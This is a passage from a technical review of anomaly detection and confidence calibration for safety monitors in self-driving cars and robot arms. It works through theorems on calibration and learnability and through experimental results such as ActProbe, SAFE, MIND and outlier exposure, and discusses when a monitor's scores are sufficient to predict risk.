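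An engineer can't determine from this equivalence whether calibration in the training environments will extend to new ones. Wald and colleagues address that question with a theorem about a simplified case. The label is 1 with the same probability $\eta$ in every environment, and the features follow a Gaussian distribution for each label. Some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere. The other $d_{sp}$ features are spurious, meaning that their averages and spread for each label change with the environment. The linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, $t = w^\top x$, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability.

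If this classifier is calibrated in more than $2d_{sp}$ training environments, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero, so it is also calibrated in all other environments of this kind. With 10 spurious features, the theorem requires at least 21 environments. The environments must also differ enough from one another, but randomly drawn ones almost surely do.

The reason is visible in the log-odds of the label. In environment $i$, let $m_i$ be the distance between the averages of $t$ for the two labels, and let $v_i$ be the variance of $t$ around each average. Then

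$$\ln\frac{\Pr(Y=1 \mid t)}{\Pr(Y=0 \mid t)} = \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{m_i}{v_i}\,t$$

The classifier's output depends only on $t$, so it can be correct in every environment only if $m_i/v_i$ is the same in all of them. Giving a spurious feature a non-zero weight makes this ratio vary between environments. A few environments might still have equal ratios by coincidence, but with enough environments, the ratios are all equal only if the spurious feature's weight is zero.

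The theorem doesn't carry over directly to the car, mainly because Wald and colleagues assume that the environment has no direct effect on the label. With such an effect, they note, the relation between features and label could be arbitrarily different in a new environment. A steering fault has this kind of effect, since it can push the car off its line whatever the camera shows. There are enough environments, because the 11 kinds of perturbation are more than twice the number of calibrator inputs, which is three.

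Other conditions of the theorem fail too. It assumes that the share of positive labels is fixed, but the share of safe frames varies between faults. Clipped scores are not Gaussian because they pile up at 0 and 1, and the temperature formula is not linear in the scores. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so each one adds little new information.

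The theorem also assumes a classifier that is calibrated in each environment separately. Mao and colleagues instead fitted the two weights on one pool of nominal and perturbed drives, which Wald and colleagues call "naive" calibration. Wald and colleagues compared naive calibration with a "robust" version that minimises the error in the worst training environment. On satellite images, with a conventionally trained network, accuracy in the worst region of the test set was 32.6% before calibration, 33.1% after the naive version and 37.2% after the robust one. On tissue images from a new hospital, both versions raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.2%. A third method, which penalised calibration errors in each environment while fine-tuning the network, reached 44.2% on the satellite images and 75.8% on the tissue images. Calibrating by environment can therefore help well outside the theorem's conditions,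 though Wald and colleagues say their theory motivates the method but does not fully justify it.

### Two faults with the same scores

Anomaly detection can be perfect even when sufficiency fails. Suppose a hazy lens and a worn steering servo both always produce a prediction of 0.9, a perception score of 0.8 and a dynamics score of 0.2, while the perception score never exceeds 0.5 in nominal driving. An alarm set at a perception score of 0.6 then catches every faulty moment with no false alarms, for an AUROC of 1. But the car stays safe in 80% of the moments with the hazy lens and only 40% of those with the worn servo.

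A calibrator fitted on drives with the hazy lens returns 0.8, which is correct for new drives with that fault but 0.4 too high for the worn servo. More hazy-lens drives or a more flexible calibrator would not help, because both faults produce the same three numbers. Any function of those numbers returns the same value $q$ for both faults, so the two errors, $|q-0.8|$ and $|q-0.4|$, add up to at least 0.4. If the training data contained both faults in equal proportion, the calibrator would return 0.6. It would be perfectly calibrated on the combined data but wrong by 0.2 for each fault, like the classifier in the two hospitals.

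The calibrator can separate the two faults only if it has more information, such as a score for how well the wheels follow the steering commands. But each added score makes it less likely that a new fault's scores will resemble any in the training data. If the calibrator received the whole image, it could tell almost any two visual faults apart, but it would have to extrapolate to each new one. The scores therefore need to be coarse enough that new faults resemble old ones, but detailed enough to separate faults that differ in risk.

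### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, found a similar mismatch with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The trained controller succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 cm. One of their anomaly scores came from a learned model of the arm's dynamics and measured how badly the model predicted the next state:

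| Change | Detection AUROC | Successful episodes | Critical episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 0.99 | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 0.78 | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 56 | 36 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 0.77 | 89 | 12 |
| Box already moving | 0.98 | 44 | 68 |

The heavy box and the box near the edge were about equally easy to detect, but the heavy box led to critical episodes two and a half times as often. The sphere and the moving box were also equally easy to detect, but the sphere led to 36 critical episodes and the moving box to 68. How well a score detects a change is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. These comparisons don't directly test sufficiency, because two changes can have the same AUROC without having the same scores, and Haider and colleagues did not compare moments with equal safety predictions.

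Haider and colleagues also tested whether the alarms came in time. They replayed each critical episode and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until they found the last step at which stopping would have prevented the fall. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before that step. With a threshold set on ordinary episodes, the dynamics score averaged, over the five changes, a timely warning in 65% of the cases that needed one and a false-alarm rate of 81%. Its AUROC for the moving box was almost perfect, but it gave a timely warning in only 29% of the moving-box cases that needed one.

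The false alarms come from harmless novelty, where the situation is unfamiliar but the system still works. In a milder example from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, an image classifier that was 94% accurate still classified 80% of the images correctly after they were made clearly brighter. The same problem occurs with language models, where one monitor tested by Feng and colleagues flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. In the car, harmless novelty makes the calibrator reduce its confidence in reliable predictions.

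The opposite failure occurs when danger looks familiar. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al.) simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the true labels to reject every novel image and accept every familiar one. In most of the tests with unfamiliar kinds of objects, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier had made them on familiar images. It missed even more when the novel images were altered versions of familiar ones. Better novelty detection therefore cannot solve this problem. When a dangerous moment has low anomaly scores, the car's calibrator applies only its base temperature, so a confident prediction stays confident however unsafe the car is.

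### What no method can promise

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines novelty detection from nominal data alone as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable as the nominal data grow, whichever of the permitted kinds of novel data it later encounters. The paper proves that the task is not learnable if every combination of nominal and novel data is permitted, including combinations that overlap. When the same input could be either nominal or novel, the best decision depends on how common each is, and nominal data contain no information about that.

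Learning to detect anomalies can still be impossible when nominal and novel data are kept apart. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for this case, which applies to many classifiers of limited flexibility, and conclude that nobody should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere. A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so choosing a better threshold would not be enough to solve the problem.

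Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the classifier's flexibility and let the amount of data needed differ from case to case. Detection was still not always learnable, because any finite set of nominal examples is compatible with infinitely many combinations of nominal and novel data. This result disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that modest assumptions can make detection learnable. One is a minimum distance between nominal and novel data. Another is that the two don't overlap and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly.

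These theorems concern recognising novelty, but even perfect recognition would not reveal the risk. Suppose a predictor returns a safety probability $q$ for a fault that was absent from its training data. Without further assumptions, those data are equally compatible with the car always being safe under this fault and with it never being safe, so $q$ is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Requiring a minimum distance between nominal and faulty images doesn't help, because it limits the fault's appearance but not its effect on the car. Sufficiency rules out such cases by assumption. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how each fault affects the car's movement and, through it, the next camera images.

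## How different faults can produce the same symptoms

A worn steering servo and an overloaded processor can both leave the car in the wrong place on the track. If the anomaly score responds to that shared effect rather than its cause, a calibrator can handle both faults without having been trained on either. In the earlier example, the dark hall produced numbers similar to those from the frosted images in the calibrator's training data only by coincidence. These two faults have a causal reason to produce similar numbers, because they act on the same car through the same loop.

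Mao and colleagues tested the idea that a score that looks only at images should miss faults that begin outside the image, or respond to them late. They call this the perception-dynamics gap, and they built the separate dynamics score to close it. Their central finding is that the gap was small on their car, so the extra score was mostly unnecessary.

### From the steering to the camera

Blur changes the next image immediately, but a steering fault takes longer because the car has to move first. Suppose the servo adds a constant push to the left. In the first frame the car is still on its line, so the view is familiar and the autoencoder rebuilds it well. As the car drifts left, the controller responds by steering right. In a simplified model of a straight track, the car settles where the correction cancels the push. If the controller corrects by $K$ for each centimetre of displacement and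 the fault adds $b$, the car settles $b/K$ centimetres off its line. With $K = 0.02$ and $b = 0.1$, that is 5 cm. With $b = 0.5$ it would be 25 cm, if the car stayed on the track that long. The reconstruction error rises if the nominal drives contain few views from that position.

The score in this example depends on the part of the fault that the controller fails to correct. A push that the controller almost cancels barely changes the camera view and puts the car in little danger, while a strong push changes the view more and puts the car in more danger. The safety predictor also works from the camera image, so an unfamiliar view makes its output less reliable whichever fault caused it. These two facts make sufficiency more plausible than it would be for faults that shared a score by coincidence.

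The actual faults were more complicated. Mao and colleagues describe the steering bias in one place as random noise on the steering and throttle commands and in another as a persistent offset. An offset would cause the steady drift described above, whereas noise would make the car weave. Their latency fault combined variable delays with a camera feed that froze and then resumed. The reconstruction error of a frozen image stays the same while the car moves, so the symptom can appear only once the feed resumes and shows the car's new position.

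### The evidence from the car

To test detection, Mao and colleagues compared the scores on 890 nominal test samples with the scores under each fault. The AUROCs were:

| Fault | Perception score | Dynamics score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.899 | 0.608 | 0.897 |
| Blur | 0.798 | 0.516 | 0.785 |
| Steering bias | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.843 |
| Latency | 0.809 | 0.558 | 0.810 |
| Mean | 0.830 | 0.588 | 0.834 |

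The perception score detected the steering and latency faults slightly better than it detected blur, although blur is a fault in the image itself. The dynamics score, designed for steering and timing faults, was barely better than guessing on latency, but adding it raised the AUROC for steering bias from 0.813 to 0.843.

The calibration results follow the same pattern. Averaging the predictor's outputs over altered images, without any anomaly score, gave a mean ECE of 0.162 under the faults. Adding only the dynamics score lowered it to 0.148, and adding only the perception score lowered it to 0.116. Using both scores also gave 0.116, which was not significantly different from using the perception score alone (p = 0.66). Even under steering bias, the fault that the dynamics score detected best, the perception score alone gave 0.078 and both scores together gave 0.076.

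These results fit the common-effect explanation but don't establish it. Mao and colleagues infer from the detection figures that steering affected the camera views, but they do not report how the perception score changed as the car moved away from its line. They also describe the images under both faults as normal-looking. The claim that the views had become unfamiliar could still be true, because a view from an unusual position may look ordinary to a person but be hard for the autoencoder to rebuild.

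The safety labels allow a rough check of whether the perception score detects only that the car is beyond the safety limit. A score that did only this would be 1 in 52.4% of the frames with steering bias and in 47.5% of the nominal frames. Its AUROC would be 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares, which gives 0.52 for steering bias and 0.55 for latency. (This uses the share for all nominal drives, and the share in the four test drives may differ.) The perception score reached 0.81 on both faults, so it must respond to more than crossing the limit. It may respond to how far off the line the car is, the angle at which it faces the track, or a difference between recording sessions that is unrelated to the fault.

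### Why the warning can come late

Even if the common-effect explanation is right, the score can rise only after the fault has changed the view. The averaging over 100 frames then adds a further delay. Take the earlier illustrative values, a nominal error of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and suppose that each view from the drifting car has an error of 0.014. After $n$ such frames, the perception score is

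$$\rho = \frac{0.004 \times n/100}{2 \times 0.002} = \frac{n}{100}$$

The score reaches 0.5 only after 50 frames, which is the safety predictor's full prediction horizon and lasts 2.5 seconds at 20 frames a second. If the views are much stranger, with an error of 0.030, the score reaches 0.5 after ten frames. The detection figures don't show this delay because they pool samples from whole drives, regardless of how long the fault had been acting.

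In the seconds before a faulty servo makes a car drift, that car can produce the same image, prediction and low perception score as a healthy car, even though the two face different risks. Unless the dynamics score differs between the cars, the scores are not sufficient to predict risk in those seconds. They may be sufficient again once the faulty car has drifted. Averaging over a whole drive can hide the early failure, particularly if the drift lasts much longer than the seconds before it.

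The score may also partly measure danger that is already present. The safety labels measure the vehicle's distance from the line, and that same distance makes the view unfamiliar. Mao and colleagues write that a dynamics fault "drives the vehicle off-track" and that the perception score then picks up the resulting images. In those cases the score detects a violation that has already happened instead of predicting it.

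A score that only describes the present can still be useful. It is often a decent short-range forecast, because a car that is far off its line now will probably still be off it five frames later. A late alarm may also leave time to slow down before the car hits something, and it works without anyone having listed the possible faults in advance. But an operator who needs to act before the car leaves its line needs a score that rises while the view is still normal. Measurements of lead time could establish whether the score does this, as could open-loop replays in which the car cannot respond to the fault, but the AUROC and ECE figures cannot.

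Some faults have no visible effect until it is too late. For example, weak brakes don't change the view on a straight where the car never brakes. Mao and colleagues recommend the dynamics score for such faults and for open-loop control, where the images don't depend on the commands. But the score's mean detection AUROC in their experiment was only 0.588, which is little evidence that it would be good enough.

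### Robot arms that fail in similar ways

Researchers can study common symptoms more directly in robot arms, because the failures are easier to see. Many recent arms run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activations of several VLAs during successful and failed attempts, then trained small networks to turn last-layer activations into a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each moment separately and adds up the results, while another, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network.

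A two-dimensional map of one VLA's activations on ten simulated tabletop tasks placed the failed attempts from different tasks in the same region, which the researchers call a "failure zone". In one attempt, the activations entered the zone after the robot dropped a pot. The failures also looked alike from outside, with unstable commands and the arm moving into odd positions and out of the camera's view. Another VLA, OpenVLA, mostly froze or shook in place when it failed. Its failures formed many small clusters instead of one zone, but SAFE-MLP detected them about equally well on new tasks (AUROC 0.735) and familiar ones (0.727).

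Results were less encouraging on a real arm, where Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and placing a lid on a pot. Successes and failures no longer separated clearly on the map, and none of the methods they tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks. They suspect the failures were too diverse to share a meaning. This is what the common-effect explanation would predict, although the real arm differed from the simulations in many other ways.

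### Two numbers from the robot's plans

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, leave out the images and the internal activations and use only the commands. Many VLAs plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Two consecutive plans therefore overlap. The first of ActProbe's two signals, the temporal consistency error (TCE), measures how much the plans disagree where they overlap. The second, the action chunk magnitude (ACM), measures how large the planned movements are:

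$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-s}-a_{t+i\mid t}\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{ACM}_t = \lVert a_t \rVert$$

Each plan covers $H$ steps, the robot executes $s$ of them before planning again, and every movement consists of $D$ numbers. $a_{t+i\mid t-s}$ is the movement for step $t+i$ in the old plan, and $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the movement for the same step in the new plan. If the old plan for two overlapping steps was (2, 2) and the new one is (−1, 1), with one number per movement, the squared differences are 9 and 1 and the TCE is 5. A robot that cannot grasp a cup may keep making large corrections to its plan, whether the cup is slippery or the camera has moved.

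A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters turns the two signals into a failure probability. It also receives the time step and a numerical encoding of the written task. Huang and colleagues trained it on successful and failed attempts, then measured how well it could tell them apart from the first quarter of each attempt. The AUROCs on tasks from training ("seen") and on held-out tasks ("unseen") were:

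| VLA and simulator | ActProbe, seen | ActProbe, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.589 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.559 | 0.809 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.709 | 0.613 | 0.742 | 0.615 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.749 | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.710 |

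On π0 with LIBERO, ActProbe and SAFE-LSTM both do well on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks ActProbe's score falls by 0.087 and SAFE-LSTM's by 0.190. Huang and colleagues argue that internal activations mix the robot's behaviour with the scene's appearance, so a small network overfits to the training scenes. But with π0.5, both SAFE versions beat ActProbe on seen tasks, and SAFE-LSTM comes within 0.007 of it on unseen ones. SAFE-MLP also beats ActProbe on seen tasks with OpenVLA. LIBERO had only three held-out tasks and RoboCasa seven, so a few easy or difficult tasks could shift these figures noticeably.

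The length of an attempt may also affect the scores. Gu and colleagues point out that in LIBERO a successful attempt ends early, while a failed one runs until time is up. A detector that only counted steps could then look perfect, so in their tests they cut all attempts at a task to the same length. Huang and colleagues use the first quarter of each attempt, which contains more steps for a long failure than for a short success. This difference could favor a score that tends to rise with time, and ActProbe receives the time step as an input.

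Another experiment suggests that adding information can make transfer worse. Huang and colleagues gave an early version of ActProbe six more inputs describing the position and velocity of the robot's hand. With GR00T, the AUROC hardly changed on seen tasks (0.769 to 0.772) but fell from 0.733 to 0.689 on unseen tasks. With OpenVLA, the AUROC on unseen tasks fell from 0.730 to 0.626. A hand position that indicates a problem in one kitchen task may be normal in another.

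The two signals do not have the same meaning in every task either. When Huang and colleagues removed the task description, the AUROC dropped from 0.823 to 0.628 on coffee-making tasks and from 0.830 to 0.706 on tasks that involve opening doors and drawers. With a description from an unrelated category, the AUROC on coffee-making tasks fell to 0.400, which is worse than guessing. So even when the history of both signals is known, the risk still depends on the task. This is a failure of sufficiency, with the task in place of the anomaly type. The planning signals are a shared symptom, but the network needs the task description to interpret them.

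### An unseen task is not an unseen anomaly

These experiments test the predictor on tasks that were left out of training, but they don't introduce new faults. The robot, the VLA and the simulator stay the same, and the training data contain plenty of failures. If the arm misses its grasp on a bowl in training and on a mug in the test, the task is new but the failure is familiar. This is like training on a car's steering fault and then testing the same fault on another track. To test an unseen anomaly, the researchers would have to introduce a fault that was absent from all the training attempts, such as a worn gripper or a delayed camera. The results in the table are therefore evidence that symptoms carry over between settings, but only indirect evidence that they carry over between causes.

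In a harder test, Huang and colleagues moved ActProbe from a simulated arm to a real humanoid robot without retraining it or adjusting its alarm threshold. They counted a trial as correct if the detector raised an alarm during a failure or stayed silent during a success. ActProbe was correct in 6 of 12 trials with a pear and 5 of 12 with a milk carton, while SAFE-MLP was correct in 2 and 3. ActProbe's total of 11 out of 24 is a poor result, although Huang and colleagues describe it as successful transfer. Because each trial is either a failure or a success, the better of two trivial detectors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, would have been correct at least 12 times. ActProbe's signals may still have ranked the trials usefully, with a threshold from simulation that didn't suit the real robot, but we can't tell from the counts alone.

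Unstable plans are only one kind of symptom. A robot can consistently put the wrong object in the bowl without revising its plans. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), separates erratic failures from failures of task progress and uses a different monitor for each. One detects erratic failures from inconsistent actions, and the other uses a model that interprets images and text to check whether the task is moving forward.

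### Failures that end before the symptom appears

A monitor that depends on symptoms can only detect a failure that lasts long enough to produce them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) shows this limit most clearly. Its method, MIND, breaks a VLA's activations into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. It keeps the features that reliably accompany a recognisable fact, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". The monitor tracks which of these are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. A logistic model turns this record into a failure score.

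When Ahmed and colleagues trained the monitor, they marked where each failed attempt went wrong and left out the earlier frames, so the monitor learned what failure looks like once it has begun. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of the failures, with false alarms in 3% of the successful attempts, and the median alarm came ten steps after the failure started. With OpenVLA, the median delay was between 17 and 28 steps. Ahmed and colleagues consider it an advantage that few alarms came before the failure, because an early alarm may be a reaction to an irrelevant difference between attempts. That argument is reasonable for a detector, but it means the monitor was not built to predict failures.

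The limit appeared in a test on a physical arm that had to stack two cups inside a third. The arm failed in 14 of 22 attempts. The best monitor caught eight of these failures and raised one false alarm in the eight successful attempts. It caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned. Its AUROC was 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.90, so it may have been no better than guessing. This monitor was also the best of several versions that Ahmed and colleagues had specified in advance, and their main version scored 0.60.

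The four missed failures were hardly new to the monitor. Ahmed and colleagues scored each attempt with a monitor they had fitted to all the others, so the training data still contained failures on the first cup. But the data showed little of what followed a failure, because an operator stopped the arm about two seconds after things went wrong. Only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% in the OpenVLA simulations, where a failed attempt ran to the step limit.

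To check whether the small number of attempts was the cause, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the OpenVLA analysis with as few attempts as they had on the real arm. The median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. They conclude that the length of the recorded failure matters more than the number of attempts. If so, high scores in simulation partly reflect how long the robot is allowed to keep failing, and a robot near people could rarely be left to fail for that long.

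### Disagreement between two networks

The common symptom can also arise inside the perception system, without any movement. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, want to know when an object detector has overlooked a person. The cause may be fog, an unusual pose or a person half hidden behind a car. Their method compares the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. Two trained encoders turn these features into lists of 64 numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

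$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

The encoders learn from labelled images to produce a small angle when YOLOv8 finds everyone and a large one when it misses somebody. The system accepts an image if $s$, the cosine of this angle, is above 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 33 degrees. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, because their cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.125. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore expect an unfamiliar image to produce a warning by default. But a trained encoder doesn't return random directions for unfamiliar images, so the geometry makes a warning plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

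The method worked well on ordinary photographs, where YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images and 84.5% of those in the images the system accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 5% of the safe images, then kept it fixed for six new kinds of image: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. On average, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of the people in all the new images and 34.2% of those in the accepted ones. In bad weather the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, a simpler method that measures how unusual YOLOv8's features are did better, with 34.1% against 29.5%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and new images, which contradicts these results.

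The score transferred to the new kinds of image better than the threshold did. Its AUROC for telling safe images from unsafe ones was 0.929 on the ordinary photographs and averaged 0.803 across the new kinds. Averaged over all false-alarm rates, YOLOv8 found 55.8% of the people in the accepted images of the new kinds, so a stricter threshold would have helped. The angle seems to matter less than combining the two networks. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier on the same features, the average on the new images was again 34.2%, whereas a classifier using only DINO's features reached 30.0%. The disagreement between the networks still indicated which images were riskier, but choosing a safe threshold for sketches or tattoos would have required some labelled examples of them.

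## What training on some anomalies teaches about others

Engineers can't record a fault before it occurs, but they can train a predictor on other anomalies. These may be recordings altered by perturbations, like the 11 kinds used to train the car's calibrator, or unrelated photographs from the web. At best, the predictor learns a rule that also holds for new faults, such as lowering its confidence as images become harder to reconstruct, but it may learn only to recognise the anomalies it was trained on.

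Training on substitute anomalies can improve or worsen the detection of new kinds. In one experiment, it raised the detection of one new kind from 14% to 92% and lowered the detection of another from 92% to 29%. The effect depends largely on which part of the predictor the engineer trains on the substitutes. Some methods use them to change the anomaly score itself. Others, like the car's, learn the score from nominal data alone and use anomalies only to fit a small function on top of it.

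### Outlier exposure

The best-known way to train the score itself is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced for images and text. An ordinary image classifier often gives one of its classes a high probability even when the image shows none of them. Outlier exposure penalises this. The network trains on familiar images $x$ with labels $y$, and on outliers $x'$ from another dataset, to minimise

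$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\ln f_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ln f_c(x')\Bigr]$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, $k$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty (0.5 for images). The penalty is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly across the classes. With ten classes, a probability of 0.1 for each gives a penalty of 2.30, while 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 4.15. After training, an image counts as anomalous if its largest class probability is low.

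One classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). Its training outliers came from a collection of 80 million web images, and its test anomalies came from other datasets. Training on the outliers raised its average detection AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978. For a similar classifier with 100 classes, the average rose from 0.731 to 0.879. The training outliers didn't have to look like the test anomalies. A network that read house numbers became much better at telling emojis from digits after training with web photographs as outliers. At a threshold that caught 95% of the emojis, the share of house numbers that raised a false alarm fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

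More varied outliers helped, up to a point. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed the ten-class network to outliers from 10, 30 or 50 other classes and measured the AUPR, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold varies. Guessing would give about 17% in their tests. The network scored 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively, and further classes barely helped. Outliers that were too easy to spot were less useful. In the text experiments, detection improved when the researchers edited the outliers to look more like the familiar text. They suggest that the network could otherwise separate the two by superficial cues.

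### The same noise, two results

An easy way to make substitute anomalies is to add random noise to familiar images. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier with these images as outliers, it quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other anomalies no better than before.

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) got much better results with noise in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, a forerunner of density-aware calibration. They left the classifier unchanged and used noisy images only to fit a calibrator. They added Gaussian noise to each image at one of ten strengths, spaced so that the classifier's accuracy fell in even steps from its normal level to guessing. They then tested the calibrators on other changes, which were rotations, shifts, shears and zooms for CIFAR-10 and included blur, fog and snow for the larger ImageNet collection.

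Averaged over the 11 networks in the main results, the ECE under these changes was 0.153 without calibration. Fitting a single temperature on unaltered images lowered it to 0.106, and fitting one on noisy images lowered it to 0.074. Isotonic regression, which adjusts the network's confidence with a step function instead of a single number, gave an ECE of 0.152 when fitted on unaltered images and 0.060 when fitted on noisy ones. Some of the ImageNet tests, such as shot noise and speckle noise, closely resembled the training noise, but both methods also improved on all four CIFAR-10 networks, where the tests did not resemble it.

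A classifier trained on whole images can learn to respond to noise in the pixels. A calibrator that receives only the stated confidence can learn only how far to trust a given confidence when image quality varies, and what it learned from noisy images also applied to rotated ones. One experiment measured detection and the other calibration, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the results fit the idea that a small function on top of a fixed model has less room to memorise the substitute anomalies it was trained on.

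A calibrator can also be too simple. A single temperature fitted on noisy images had to serve both clear and ruined ones, so on unaltered images it left an error about as large as no calibration. For one ImageNet network, VGG19, fitting the temperature on noisy images also raised the average error under the test changes from 0.045 to 0.093, above the uncalibrated 0.057. Isotonic regression, which has many steps to adjust, stayed well calibrated on unaltered images, and fitting it on noisy ones lowered the error under the test changes for all 11 networks. Tomani and colleagues suspect that the temperature methods weren't flexible enough to cover the whole range. The car's calibrator avoids this problem by raising the temperature as the anomaly scores rise.

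### How labelled anomalies can damage a score

A score that trains on anomalies can become worse at detecting others. To measure this, *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* compares a score $s$ learned from normal data with a score $s'$ learned from normal data and some labelled anomalies. Each gets a threshold at which 5% of normal items raise a false alarm. The *relative scoring bias* is the difference in the share of anomalies that the two detect, known as the true positive rate or TPR:

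$$\xi(s,s') = \mathrm{TPR}(s') - \mathrm{TPR}(s)$$

A positive relative scoring bias means that the labelled anomalies helped. If detection of one kind of anomaly falls from 92% to 29%, the bias for that kind is −0.63.

The experiments cover six models in two groups. In the first group, Deep SVDD maps normal data close to a central point and uses distance from that point as the anomaly score. Its two supervised versions, Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier, also push labelled anomalies away from the point. The second group is an autoencoder and two supervised versions of it, which also learn to reconstruct labelled anomalies badly.

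There are three datasets: 70,000 small images of clothing, 6,435 satellite images of soil and crops, and 100,000 recordings of mobile-network signals, some of which contain attacks. In each dataset, one class served as normal, another supplied the labelled anomalies, and the researchers tested each remaining class separately. For the clothing, they trained on 6,000 images of tops and 600 labelled anomalies. The table gives the share of each new class that the detector caught, averaged over 100 runs. The first column is Deep SVDD, which had no labelled anomalies, and the others are Deep SAD:

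| New anomaly | No labelled anomalies | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullovers | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Coats | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dresses | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Bags | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Boots | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sandals | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

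Training on shirts made the detector far better at finding coats and pullovers, which look like shirts, but far worse at finding boots, which it had almost always caught before. Training on sneakers helped with other footwear and bags and left the rest almost unchanged. The difference seems to depend on how closely the labelled anomalies resemble the normal data, which here are tops. Shirts look much like tops, so the network has to change its score a lot to separate them. It may come to rely more on small details of collars and sleeves and less on the overall shape that had made boots easy to detect. Sneakers are already easy to tell from tops, so the network doesn't have to change its score as much.

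The mobile-network data show the same pattern. After training on one narrowband attack, Deep SAD caught 93% of another narrowband attack that Deep SVDD had almost always missed, but detection of a wideband attack fell from 99% to 38%. Training on some anomalies can also make autoencoders worse at detecting others. This matters for the car because its perception score is a reconstruction error. Training one of the supervised autoencoders on shirts cut its detection of trousers from 59% to 7% and of sneakers from 74% to 47%.

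The car's perturbed recordings cannot cause this kind of damage, because both of the car's scores come from nominal drives and stay fixed while the calibrator learns. The recordings also cannot improve the scores, so adding more of them does not help with a fault that leaves both scores low.

### The case for variety

In the clothing table, the mixture of shirts and sneakers gives the best average. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, offer a theoretical reason why variety should help. They derive an upper limit on a detector's error from several terms, including its error on the training data, the flexibility of the network and the number of examples. The term that depends on variety is

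$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{train}}} \epsilon(h, h^*)$$

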